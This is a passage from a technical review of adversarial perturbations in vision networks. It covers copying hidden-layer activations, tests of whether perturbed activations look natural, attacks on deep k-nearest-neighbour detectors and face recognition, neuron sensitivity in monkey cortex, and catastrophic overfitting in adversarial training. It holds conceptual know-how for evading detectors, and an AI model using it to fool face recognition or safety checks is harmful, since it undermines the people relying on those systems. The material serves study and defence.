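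Both results can hold. Salman and colleagues examined a path that a search on the real network had already found. The linearised search instead picks the perturbation that scores best under the approximation, which tends to be one whose effect the approximation overstates. An approximation can therefore be good along one path and still be a poor guide to choosing among all paths. Also, cosine similarity to two end points only summarises how 1,024 numbers change.

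Salman and colleagues also found that the embedding changed about a hundred times as fast along the directions the search took as along random ones. The √d rule for aligned and random changes gives a factor of 388 for 150,528 input values, which is the same order of magnitude.

### Networks with random weights

To test whether feature adversaries exploit something that networks learn from photographs, Sabour and colleagues repeated the search on CaffeNet with random weights. They either drew the weights from the distribution that engineers use to start training or adjusted them to be orthonormal, which means that the weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other.

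| Layer and budget | Trained | Random, orthonormal | Random, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC7, ε = 5 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| FC7, ε = 10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| FC7, ε = 25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Conv2, ε = 5 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Conv2, ε = 10 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Conv2, ε = 25 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

In FC7, an untrained network with orthonormal weights was as easy to manipulate as the trained one. The arrangement of layers, with a large image feeding into a much smaller vector, may therefore be enough to make copying possible. The paper cautiously describes the network's structure as one factor that may be significant.

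The weights still affect how easily activations can be copied. Copying FC7 at a budget of 5 was considerably harder with ordinary random weights, and copying Conv2 was easier in the trained network than in either random one. Training can also help the defender, since networks trained on perturbed images have more stable activations. Sabour and colleagues measured only distances in the random networks, so their experiment shows that activations there can approach a guide's, but not how they compare with the natural distribution.

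### Three checks of naturalness

An activation vector could be close to the guide's and still be unnatural, if it differs from the guide's in a direction that ordinary images never produce. Sabour and colleagues compared the perturbed activations with those of the guide's natural neighbours in three ways.

The first check measures how isolated an activation vector is. It takes the vector's average distance to its three nearest neighbours and ranks that average against those of all training images of the same class. A vector in an empty region would rank among the most isolated. The check does not count the guide as a neighbour of the perturbed image, because the search was designed to place them close together.

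On 100 pairs with a perturbation budget of 10, the perturbed image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in 71% of cases on CaffeNet and 87% on GoogLeNet. They shared at least two of the three in 95% of cases on CaffeNet and 100% on GoogLeNet. The median difference in rank was about 6 percentage points on CaffeNet and 2 on GoogLeNet. In a class of 1,000 images, 6 points is 60 places. The largest difference on CaffeNet was 65 points.

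The second check builds a small statistical model of the guide's surroundings, in five steps:

1. Find the guide's 20 nearest natural neighbours, by cosine distance.
2. Choose 15 of them at random and fit a probabilistic PCA model. This is a Gaussian distribution with its own variance along each of a few main directions and one shared variance in all the others.
3. Move the centre of the Gaussian to the guide.
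4. Calculate the log-likelihood of the perturbed activations and subtract the guide's. The result is at most zero, because the guide is now the most likely point.
5. Do the same for the five neighbours left out of the fit and for the 41st to 50th nearest neighbours, and compare the distributions.

Suppose the model has a standard deviation of 10 along its main directions and 1 in the others. Moving 3 units from the guide along a main direction lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.045, but moving 3 units in one of the other directions lowers it by 4.5. The check therefore mainly penalises differences from the guide in directions where its natural neighbours vary little. The perturbed activations fitted the model well in both FC7 and an earlier pooling layer. The results were similar whether the guides came from the network's training images or from images it had not been trained on.

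The third check makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It takes the same kind of reference set, x_1 to x_k, now standing for the neighbours' activation vectors, and compares the directions in which they lie as seen from the guide g and from another point z:

Ω(z, g) = (1/k) · Σ ⟨x_i − z, x_i − g⟩ / (‖x_i − z‖ · ‖x_i − g‖).

Each term is the cosine of the angle between the direction from z to a neighbour and the direction from the guide to the same neighbour. If z coincides with the guide, Ω is 1. If z is far outside the cluster, all the neighbours lie in roughly the same direction from it, and Ω is low. The perturbed activations again behaved like points within the guide's neighbourhood.

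However, all three checks give better scores to vectors closer to the guide, and the search minimises that distance. Suppose the reference neighbours are 1 unit from the guide. Another natural neighbour, also 1 unit away but in a direction at right angles to theirs, has an Ω of 0.71. A perturbed vector only half a unit away, also at right angles to the reference neighbours, scores 0.89, even if no natural image departs from the guide in that direction. In the Gaussian example, a point half a unit off the main directions loses only 0.125.

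The copies in FC7 were usually much closer to the guide than images of its class are to their own nearest neighbours. Points that close to the guide would do well on these checks in many directions from it. A useful control would be to move the guide's activations the same distance in a random direction and repeat the tests, but the paper doesn't include one. The checks establish that the copies lie in a region that natural activations occupy. They are weaker evidence that the small remaining difference between the copies and the guide resembles natural variation. Tests of a whole layer's density and covariance can provide further evidence about that difference.

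The three checks also examine only where an activation lies, not how it responds to further changes in the image. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) is relevant here, although it concerns label-changing attacks. It argues that in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, small random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one, and it calls the attacked images "falsely stable". Salman and colleagues likewise report that the Jacobian's singular values differ notably between original and perturbed images. Two images can have nearly the same activations at a layer and still have different Jacobians there, so a test based on added noise might separate cases that all three checks accept.

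### Images made only to change the label

Sabour and colleagues compared their images with ones from Szegedy and colleagues' method, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. The activations of the label-changing images fitted in less well with neighbouring activations. These images' isolation ranks had little relation to those of their nearest neighbours, and a Gaussian centred on the nearest neighbour described their activations poorly.

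The two kinds of image also activated different units. The table shows the number of units active for both the source and the perturbed image, as a share of those active for at least one of them.

| Layer | Activations copied | Only the label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 78% | 94% |
| Conv3 | 60% | 85% |
| Conv5 | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

In the convolutional layers, the total share of active units changed by at most about 2 percentage points on average. Copying a guide's activations therefore switched off many of the source's units and switched on about as many others. When only the label was changed, most of the source's active units stayed active until late in the network.

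Part of this contrast may come from the size of the perturbation. A search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label stops once the label has changed, perhaps in a sparse region between two classes. The copying search can go up to its size limit to reach a populated region.

Later work suggests that label-changing attacks differ from one another. Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022), in *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, attacked three small networks trained on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. At each layer, they searched the training images of an attacked image's correct class and its new, wrong class for its nearest neighbours, and counted how many came from each class.

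In the first layers, most neighbours usually came from the correct class. After attacks that minimised the L1 or L2 size of the perturbation, this was often still true close to the last hidden layer, even though the network mislabelled the image. After L∞ attacks on the CIFAR-10 network, almost all neighbours in the later layers came from the wrong class.

Perturbation size, as well as the choice of norm, could explain the difference between the two attacks. The L∞ attack generally used its full budget, and on CIFAR-10 its perturbations had an average L2 size of 1.46, seven times the L2 attack's 0.21. But size doesn't explain everything, because an attack that changed as few pixels as possible had an even larger average L2 size, 2.19, and only a narrow majority of its images' neighbours belonged to the wrong class.

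Pócoš and colleagues also found that the activations of attacked images were generally mixed in with those of ordinary test images, whereas the activations of noise patterns that the networks classified with high confidence were not. Label-changing images can therefore fit their immediate neighbourhood less well than feature adversaries do, without being obvious outliers in the layer as a whole.

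### Neighbours at every layer

An ordinary image has matching activations at every layer, whereas a feature adversary may match its guide only from some layer upwards. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) uses this difference to test images. For each layer, the method finds the 75 training images with the most similar activations and checks whether their labels support the prediction. A credibility score compares this support with that for held-out ordinary images. Label-changing attacks generally scored low because the neighbours in early layers still came from the correct class.

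Papernot and McDaniel then used feature adversaries against their own method. To influence every layer, they copied the activations of the first one. As the guide, they chose the image from another class whose first-layer activations were already closest. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 77 brightness steps), and on 70.0% of photographed house numbers with a budget of 0.1 (about 26 steps). The successful images looked ambiguous to people or had visibly turned into another digit. This result and the slow fall in Conv2 both suggest that it is hard to copy an early layer without also copying some of the picture.

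An attacker doesn't need to copy another image's activations exactly. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) looked for perturbations that moved an image closer to a group of training images from the wrong class at all layers simultaneously. On handwritten digits, with perturbations limited to a size of 0.2, this reduced the accuracy of deep k-nearest neighbours to 17%, compared with 89% when they copied the first-layer activations of a single guide image. In the example they show, the first-layer neighbours still came mostly from the correct class, but the last-layer neighbours came almost entirely from the wrong one.

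A detector can use that mismatch, but not reliably. When Sitawarin and Wagner rejected every image with a credibility below 0.1, 28% of successful attacks still passed at a budget of 0.2 and 43% at 0.3, even though they had not designed the attack to raise credibility. Rejecting these images also reduced accuracy on clean digits from 98.8% to 91.2%. On CIFAR-10, *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* (2021) found that the method had poor robustness in a standard network and that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy worsened in deeper layers.

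### Other networks and images

Activations can also be copied in networks newer than CaffeNet. Salman and colleagues matched the embeddings of very different photographs in ImageBind and in other vision transformers, including BEiT and Swin. ImageBind then classified imperceptibly altered pictures of cats as a dog, a panda or a racing car, depending on which image's embedding they had been made to match. The experiments had no common limit on pixel changes, so their results can't be added to the table for CaffeNet. Salman and colleagues also did not repeat the three checks of naturalness.

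Face recognition systems offer a more practical standard of closeness, because they often compare activation vectors directly and accept two images as the same person if the distance is below a threshold. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, set the threshold so that a system based on the VGG Face network would wrongly accept one in 1,000 comparisons between different people. They then altered photographs of 12 people, step by step, until the activations were within that distance of another person's average activations. Systems that compared activations directly were easier to attack than the complete network with its own classification layer.

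When Rozsa and colleagues attacked the complete network, the search failed to reach 41 to 45 of about 2,620 target identities within 500 steps, depending on the person in the starting photograph. It missed roughly the same targets each time. The researchers suspect that the network has difficulty recognising these people even in ordinary photographs.

Sabour and colleagues had failures too, mainly with low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters. For some of these, they had to raise the budget until traces of the guide became visible. They also had trouble with a CaffeNet trained on ImageNet and then retrained to recognise photographic styles. The search could still match the guide's class scores, but it often stopped before the image's FC7 activations came close to the guide's. They suggest that the retraining may have distorted FC7 so that Euclidean distance there no longer usefully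 measured similarity between images.

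## Single units in networks and in monkey visual cortex

The distance between two activation vectors doesn't show how much any one unit's activation changed. An L2 change of 100 in a layer could come from one unit changing by 100 or from 10,000 units changing by 1 each. People who monitor single units need to know the largest change that a perturbation of a given size can cause in any one unit.

In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) used the same formula to measure this for units in image classifiers and neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects, and treated it as roughly equivalent to a classifier's last hidden layer.

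### The normalised sensitivity curve

Let r_i(x) be the response of unit or recording site i to image x. Its sensitivity at that image is the largest change that any perturbation within an L2 budget can cause:

s_i(x, ε) = max |r_i(x) − r_i(x + δ)| subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

Guo and colleagues average this over many images to get s_i(ε), then divide by the unit's or site's operating range σ_i:

s̃_i(ε) = s_i(ε) / σ_i.

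Dividing by σ puts network units and neurons on a common scale, because a network unit's output is in arbitrary units and a neuron's response is measured in spikes (electrical pulses) per second. Suppose a site's σ is 20 spikes per second, and the worst perturbations at some budget change its response to three images by 10, 30 and 50 spikes per second. The average change is 30, so the normalised sensitivity is 30/20 = 1.5.

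If a site's responses to photographs follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, its responses to two randomly chosen photographs differ by 1.13σ on average. A perturbation that moves the response by 1σ therefore changes it almost as much as swapping the photograph for another would.

The absolute value treats increases and decreases alike, but the network units' activations can increase more than they can decrease. Each unit is an average of ReLU outputs, so its activation can't go below zero. A unit with a mean of 0.4 and a σ of 0.3 can decrease by only 1.3σ on average, while the formula sets no upper limit on its increase. Guo and colleagues searched in both directions and usually found the larger change by increasing the activation.

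Their curves cover small perturbations, with L2 budgets between about 1 and 10. A budget of 1 spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image changes each value by 0.7 brightness steps out of 255, and a budget of 10 changes each by 6.6. Turning a single pixel from black to white takes a budget of 1.73.

### Attacking neurons through a model

An attacker can calculate the gradient of an artificial unit exactly, but nobody can do this for a neuron. Guo and colleagues instead built a model that predicted the neurons' responses and attacked the model. They started from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, meaning one that had learned from images perturbed within a fixed budget, and added a linear layer with one output for each of 21 recording sites. They then repeated the same cycle every day:

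1. For each site, search for the perturbations that most raise and most lower the model's predicted response, and keep whichever has the larger predicted effect.
2. Show the clean and perturbed images to the monkey in shuffled order, for 100 milliseconds each, and count the spikes at each site between 70 and 170 milliseconds after an image appears.
3. Refit the whole model to the new recordings.
4. Start again the next day with new photographs.

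The experiment lasted six days. At a budget of 1, the change in the neurons' responses grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth, while the data available for fitting grew from 20,000 samples to 100,000. The published curves use data from the last day, when each site had 42 images at each budget.

These curves are lower bounds on the sensitivity of the cortical sites, because the perturbations are the worst ones for the model, and the worst ones for the neurons would have at least as large an effect. The 2.7-fold gain roughly indicates how much a poor model can underestimate this sensitivity.

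Guo and colleagues' method of averaging the changes also underestimates them. Spike counts vary between showings of the same image, so the absolute difference between two counts is usually above zero even if the perturbation does nothing. To avoid counting this noise as sensitivity, they counted each change as positive if it went in the direction the previous day's model had predicted and negative if it didn't. If the model predicted three rises and the actual changes were +30, +20 and −10, the absolute values would average 20, but the signed values average 13. The noise cancels out over many images, but every wrongly predicted direction lowers the estimate.

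For the artificial units, Guo and colleagues used exact gradients, ran 100 searches of 250 steps each from random starting points, and kept the best result. A search can still miss the maximum, but these values should be much closer to it than the cortical ones.

### How far the units and the cortical sites moved

Adversarial perturbations changed the activations of units in a standard ResNet-50 by more than 10σ on average. Perturbations of the same size changed the responses of sites in monkey visual cortex by about a tenth as much. Unit activations in two adversarially trained networks, a ResNet-50 and a wider version of it, changed slightly less than the cortical responses.

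The cortical curve is a lower bound, so a better model of the monkey's neurons could only raise it, leaving the adversarially trained units even further below. But that would also bring the cortical sites closer to the standard network, so cortex's tenfold advantage over that network may partly reflect how hard neurons are to attack. A site doesn't correspond exactly to a unit, because an electrode picks up several neurons at once. Also, all 21 sites were in one animal.

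Every site's response rose significantly between budgets of 1 and 10. To check individual images, Guo and colleagues recorded ten repeats of 100 images at three sites, and the response to most of those images also rose with the budget. Random noise and blends with another photograph had much less effect than the model-guided perturbations. Guo and colleagues think this is why neuroscientists had underestimated how sensitive these neurons are to small changes.

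People could hardly see the smallest perturbations. In a separate test, 50 participants saw two images for 100 milliseconds each and judged whether they were identical. At a budget of 1, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They scored 97.4% on pairs of different photographs, so they were paying attention.

#### Changing what a site prefers

Neuroscientists often describe neurons in this part of the brain by the kinds of object they respond to most. For each site, Guo and colleagues found the most and least preferred of 1,000 image categories, then perturbed images from the least preferred category to raise the site's response. They write that a budget slightly over 2.5 was enough, on average, to match the response to preferred images. In their plotted results, however, 2.5 is the value for an example site, and the average across sites is 4.0, with a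 standard deviation of 1.6.

At a budget of 10, the perturbed images produced an average of 310 spikes per second across 17 sites, compared with 216 for clean images from the sites' preferred categories. In the 100-millisecond counting window, that is 31 spikes instead of about 22. The perturbed images usually didn't look like the preferred category.

Guo and colleagues call these images "super-stimuli". However, 216 is an average over a category, and some natural images will produce more than that, so the comparison doesn't show whether the responses were outside the site's natural range.

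### Whether fragile units make a fragile system

Guo and colleagues found it seemingly paradoxical that primate vision seems robust although its individual neurons are easy to disturb. They suggested that recognition may be less robust than people assume, or that the brain corrects the errors, either across the whole population of neurons or in a later area.

In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) reply that there is no paradox. A small perturbation could make a site that fired most for pressure gauges fire most for dogs, but this could impair recognition only if a few neurons carry the information about an object's category. They assume that the monkey was not fooled, and conclude that this information must be spread over many neurons. More generally, they argue that robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system.

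An example shows that both halves of the argument hold. If a later stage reads the average of 1,000 units that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, that average has a standard deviation of only 0.032.

| Perturbation | Change in the average | The same change in σ of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Moves one unit by 3σ | 0.003 | 0.09 |
| Moves all 1,000 units by 0.1σ in the same direction | 0.1 | 3.2 |

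A monitor that tracks single units would detect the first perturbation and miss the second, even though the second has about 33 times the effect on the later stage. A sensitivity curve for single units therefore can't replace one measured on the quantity the system uses.

Lonnqvist and colleagues' assumption about the monkey remains untested because the animal only looked at the images and never reported what it saw. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) collected such reports from people. Participants saw an image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories. Perturbations generated using a standard ResNet-50 barely changed their answers at L2 budgets up to 30. When the perturbations were generated using an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 90% of answers at a budget of 30 no longer matched the original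 image's category. Perturbations aimed at a particular wrong category made people choose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

Human recognition is thus less stable than experiments with standard networks had suggested, which supports the first of Guo and colleagues' explanations. People were still more robust than the networks and typically needed a perturbation about twice as large for the same disruption. The budget was also three times the one that produced super-stimuli. Guo and colleagues had warned that above an L2 size of 20, an attacker can change what people see by pasting in another object. Gaziv and colleagues' attacks were more efficient than mixing images, since blending in a photograph from the target category had no effect at these budgets. Their results do not establish whether perturbations aimed at single neurons, at budgets of 1 to 10, change what anyone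 sees.

### The intended change and its side effects

A perturbation chosen to move one unit may also move many others, and Guo and colleagues' sensitivity curve does not include those other changes. In a later experiment on three macaques, researchers from the same laboratory measured both the intended and the unintended changes. For each perturbation, they chose a target direction for a group of about ten recording sites, such as "raise site 3" or "raise sites 2 and 5 together".

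The intended change is Δ·u, where Δ is the vector of response changes and u is the unit vector in the target direction. The side effect is the L2 length of the part of Δ perpendicular to u, divided by √(n − 1), where n is the number of sites. For example, if the response at one target site rises by 3σ and the responses at nine other sites each change by 0.5σ, the intended change is 3σ and the side effect is 0.5σ, a ratio of 6 to 1.

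The σ here takes correlations between sites into account. The researchers transformed the responses to natural images so that the coordinates were uncorrelated and each had a standard deviation of 1. If two sites have a correlation of 0.9, for example, raising only one of them by its own standard deviation is unusual, and it counts as a change of 2.3σ after the transformation. The findings were much the same when the researchers rescaled each site separately and ignored the correlations.

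#### Why each image needs its own perturbation

The researchers first used their model to test whether adding one fixed pattern to every image would be enough to change the response. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the response to image x by g(x)·δ, where the gradient g(x) differs from image to image. The average effect of a fixed δ is therefore its dot product with the average gradient. Brightening a patch may raise the response to one photograph and lower it for another, so gradients from different images largely cancel.

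If 50 images had gradients of equal length, all at right angles to each other, the average gradient would be 1/√50, or 14%, as long as each one. A single perturbation applied to all 50 images would then have at most 14% of the average effect of perturbations made separately for each image. The model predicted an even smaller effect. As the researchers forced the perturbations for 50 photographs to become more alike, the intended change that the model predicted shrank and finally disappeared.

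This does not contradict the work of Khrulkov and Oseledets, who built a single perturbation to change a whole layer's activations on many photographs. They measured the size of the change regardless of its direction, so a rise on one image and a fall on another both counted, whereas here the two would cancel.

#### Results in the neurons

When each image had its own perturbation, the intended change in the monkeys' neurons was typically 2.7σ. At three example sites it was 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ. For single images, the intended change was 2.6 times the side effect, averaged over animals, images and target directions. When the researchers first averaged the responses over five to ten images, the ratio rose to 4.9, because side effects pointed in different directions on different images and partly cancelled.

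The perturbations also worked in a test closer to natural viewing. The monkeys saw sequences of eight crops from one scene, each shown for about as long as the eyes normally rest on one spot. The typical intended change was 2.9σ, compared with 3.2σ for isolated images in the same analysis.

These responses can lie outside the natural range even though the images look ordinary. A span of 4σ covers about 95% of a site's responses to natural images, so a change of 5.4σ moves any response that starts within that span outside it. Even a 2.7σ rise from the average response crosses the upper limit. The researchers describe the resulting patterns of activity as rarely observed and the perturbations as nearly imperceptible, though they didn't formally test this. Checking each unit's response against its usual range could catch responses that inspecting only the image would miss.

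The budget in this experiment was an upper limit on the predicted side effects, which the researchers set at values from 0.1σ to 0.5σ. The search's objective has no term for the size of the pixel changes, so the figures of 2.7σ and 5.4σ are not points on a sensitivity curve like Guo and colleagues'. Limiting the side effects also excludes some perturbations that might have moved the target further. With the limit set to zero, the search found no perturbation that moved the target at all, because the responses of some sites are too closely linked.

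#### Where the model overpredicted

The model generally predicted which target directions would be easy or hard to shift the neurons' activity along, but the activity changed less than predicted and with larger side effects relative to the intended change.

To look for the cause, the researchers replaced the monkey with units from the network on which their model was built, and fitted a new model to those units' responses. Even when they used as many images as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended change to side effect was a fifth of the predicted value. An attack designed on a fitted copy can lose much of its precision even when the copy and the original share the same architecture. Differences between the network and the brain may have added to the loss in the monkeys.

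### Sensitivity curves for models of brain responses

Researchers can attack a model of the brain without making new recordings, so they can compare many models this way. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) used this approach to compare models of human brain scans. The scans were functional MRI, which measures activity in small cubes of tissue called voxels, and covered three regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places.

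McNeal and Ratan Murty used 14 standard networks and several adversarially trained ones, and fitted a linear readout from each network's activations to the voxels. The standard networks predicted responses to new images about equally well. The researchers then searched for the perturbation that most changed each predicted response.

At an L2 budget of 5, which was below the threshold of human detection in pilot tests, a perturbed face could push the predicted response of the face region far outside its expected range. Shuffled noise of the same size had almost no effect. Most standard models' curves already rose steeply at a budget of 1, and VGG-16's was among the steepest. BLIP2, a model trained on images and text, was less sensitive, and the adversarially trained models had much flatter curves. The conference abstract *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between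 ANN-based vision encoding models* also reports that accurate models were highly sensitive to changes of at most 3/255 per value.

Two models can predict the same response to an image but have gradients of very different lengths, so small adversarial perturbations of the same size change one prediction much more than the other. Accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't reveal this difference. The gradients of the standard models also pointed in unrelated directions, so a perturbation made for one hardly affected the others. Perturbations made for adversarially trained models transferred better, and larger ones changed recognisable content, such as by making an image look more like a face.

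McNeal and Ratan Murty used a search of only five steps for a budget of 5, so the measured curves may lie well below the true maximum. They also didn't divide by σ in the main analysis, so their values can't be compared directly with Guo and colleagues', although they found that normalising made no significant difference to their results.

They reason that a model of the brain shouldn't react to changes that people can't see. Guo and colleagues' recordings cast doubt on this as a general rule, because cortical sites responded to perturbations at a budget of 1. A voxel pools far more neurons than an electrode does, so its response may be steadier, but only new scans could show how much the responses of real voxels change.

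Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons*, used real neurons to test how standard and adversarially trained models differ. They fitted one model of each kind to recordings from face-selective areas in two macaques. They then used each model to make 11 versions of each of ten photographs, meant to lower or raise a recording site's response in steps.

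Both models predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well, but the adversarially trained one gave much better control over firing. In the first monkey, the correlation between the intended steps and the firing averaged 0.86 over five sites, compared with 0.47 for the standard model. In the second monkey, the averages were 0.71 and 0.31. Prince and colleagues also made images for which the two models predicted opposite effects, and only the adversarially trained model's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses.

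A high correlation means that the response rises steadily with the intended steps, but the correlation would be just as high if every change were half as large as predicted. It is therefore consistent with the finding that models can be used to find effective perturbations even when they overestimate how much the neurons' responses will change.

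## Networks trained against a fixed budget

Adversarially trained networks have units that move far less under attack than those of standard networks. To achieve this, adversarial training looks for the weights θ that minimise

Σ_i max_(‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε) ℓ(x_i + δ, y_i; θ),

where ℓ is the loss and y_i is the correct label of image x_i. Each training step has an inner search and an outer update. The search looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, usually by projected gradient ascent. The update then changes the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The search starts again for every batch, because perturbations that worked against the old weights may not work against the new ones.

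Each step of the search for a perturbation needs its own gradient, so a search of N steps makes training roughly N times slower. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 in 69 minutes with seven-step searches and in 12 minutes with single-step ones. However, training with single-step searches sometimes fails badly.

### A straighter loss surface

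Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss around an image departs from its linearisation:

γ(ε, x) = max_(‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε) |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|.

If γ is zero, the loss is exactly linear throughout the budget. For any allowed perturbation, it follows that

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

The loss can therefore change a lot only if it is steep or if it bends. A linear loss can't be very steep, because the loss is never negative. If a perturbation raised a linear loss by 5, the opposite perturbation would lower it by 5, which is impossible if the loss started at 0.2. If the loss departs from linear by at most γ within the budget, the worst loss is at most 2ℓ(x) + 2γ, where ℓ(x) is the clean loss. With a clean loss of 0.2 and a γ of 0.1, that limit is 0.6, which still gives the correct class a probability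 of at least 55%. With a γ of 10, the limit is 20.4, which allows that probability to fall almost to zero. Qin and colleagues prove a related limit on the slope.

They then trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, varying only the number of steps in the inner search.

| Search steps in training | Typical size of γ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
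| 1 | 10 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

Qin and colleagues tested whether straightness itself makes a network robust by training on clean images and adding γ to the loss as a penalty. Trained with two search steps, this network kept 44.5% accuracy under their strongest attack, while a network given ordinary adversarial training with two steps fell to 0%. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, a version that also penalised the slope kept 47.0% accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps.

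These measurements are of the loss, a single number computed from all the class scores. Hidden units can respond nonlinearly even when γ is small, because their nonlinearities can cancel each other out or have no effect on the loss.

### Catastrophic overfitting

If the loss is linear within the budget, the single step of the fast gradient sign method finds the worst perturbation. Training with this method can work well for many epochs (passes through the training images) and then collapse, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 against a test attack that took 50 steps from each of ten starting points with a budget of 8/255.

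| Perturbations used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

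In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked a network whose robustness collapsed during training with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under a multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under the single-step attack used in training rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network would have seemed much more robust if it had been tested only with the training attack.

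The two researchers also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it. This average fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. A cosine near zero means the gradient at the image gives almost no information about the gradient a short distance away, so the single-step attack no longer finds damaging perturbations.

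To find out what could cause this collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters, using a budget of 10/255, and it collapsed too. One filter became a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine noise, and its weights grew much larger than the other filters' weights. On a clean image, this filter's pre-activations were mostly negative, so most of its ReLUs were off. Slight random noise switched nearly half of them on, which replaced much of the gradient with new terms. Setting this one filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, however, they couldn't identify individual filters responsible for the collapse.

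Wong and colleagues had suggested that random starts help because networks need to see varied perturbations, including ones that change some pixels by less than ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with multi-step searches but forced every pixel change to be exactly +ε or −ε, and robustness was about the same (50.6% versus 50.5%). They argue instead that a random start helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and the linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. When both runs used early stopping, a single step of 7/255 without a random start did about as well as training with a random start (45.4% versus 45.6%).

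### When a larger step does less

In a collapsed network, the most damaging perturbation along the attack direction can be much smaller than the budget allows. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, scaled single-step perturbations to different lengths. Before the collapse, longer perturbations lowered accuracy more. Afterwards, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full length, or 1.6 brightness steps out of 255, and rose again as the perturbation grew.

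Single-step training makes this possible because it evaluates the loss only at the end of the step. Suppose the loss along the attack direction is 0.3 at the clean image, 4 at a fifth of the step and 0.1 at the full step. The weight update uses only the loss of 0.1, so training doesn't directly lower the peak. A multi-step attack takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one, so it can find the peak.

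Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, measured how common such peaks were. They took images that the network classified correctly both when clean and after the full step, tested 100 points along the line between the two, and calculated the share of images that the network misclassified at any of those points. This share rose when robustness to multi-step attacks collapsed. The mean squared length of the loss gradient also rose, peaking at about 35 times its earlier value, which corresponds to gradients about six times as long. As further evidence, Wong and colleagues found that multi-step perturbations of a collapsed network lay further inside the budget than those of a healthy one.

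The true sensitivity curve still can't fall as the budget grows, but an estimate made by taking one full-length step at each budget can rise and then fall. To estimate the curve accurately in a collapsed network, a researcher has to search perturbations smaller than the budget as well as those that use all of it.

Kim and colleagues think these peaks may cause the collapse. As evidence, they prevented the collapse by testing several points along each step and training on the nearest misclassified one. The timing is less clear in Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's batch-by-batch measurements. While robustness was falling to zero, perturbations of 20%, 60% and 100% of the full length were about equally ineffective, and the short ones became the most damaging only later.

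The collapse doesn't require the damage to peak inside the budget either. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained a network with a single step of DeepFool, an attack that sets the length of each perturbation from the estimated distance to the nearest class boundary. That network collapsed more slowly, and longer perturbations remained more damaging throughout. The training attack failed because its perturbations had become too short.

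### Recent work on the cause

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined why training doesn't correct the problem by repeating single-step training at 8/255 and saving the weights every 100 batches. Between one save and the next, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. With a running average of the weights over recent batches, accuracy under the attack stayed at 44% to 46%.

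Pan then varied the weights along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level along the whole path, but accuracy under the ten-step attack fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value. Because the loss changes so little, training has almost no gradient to push the weights back.

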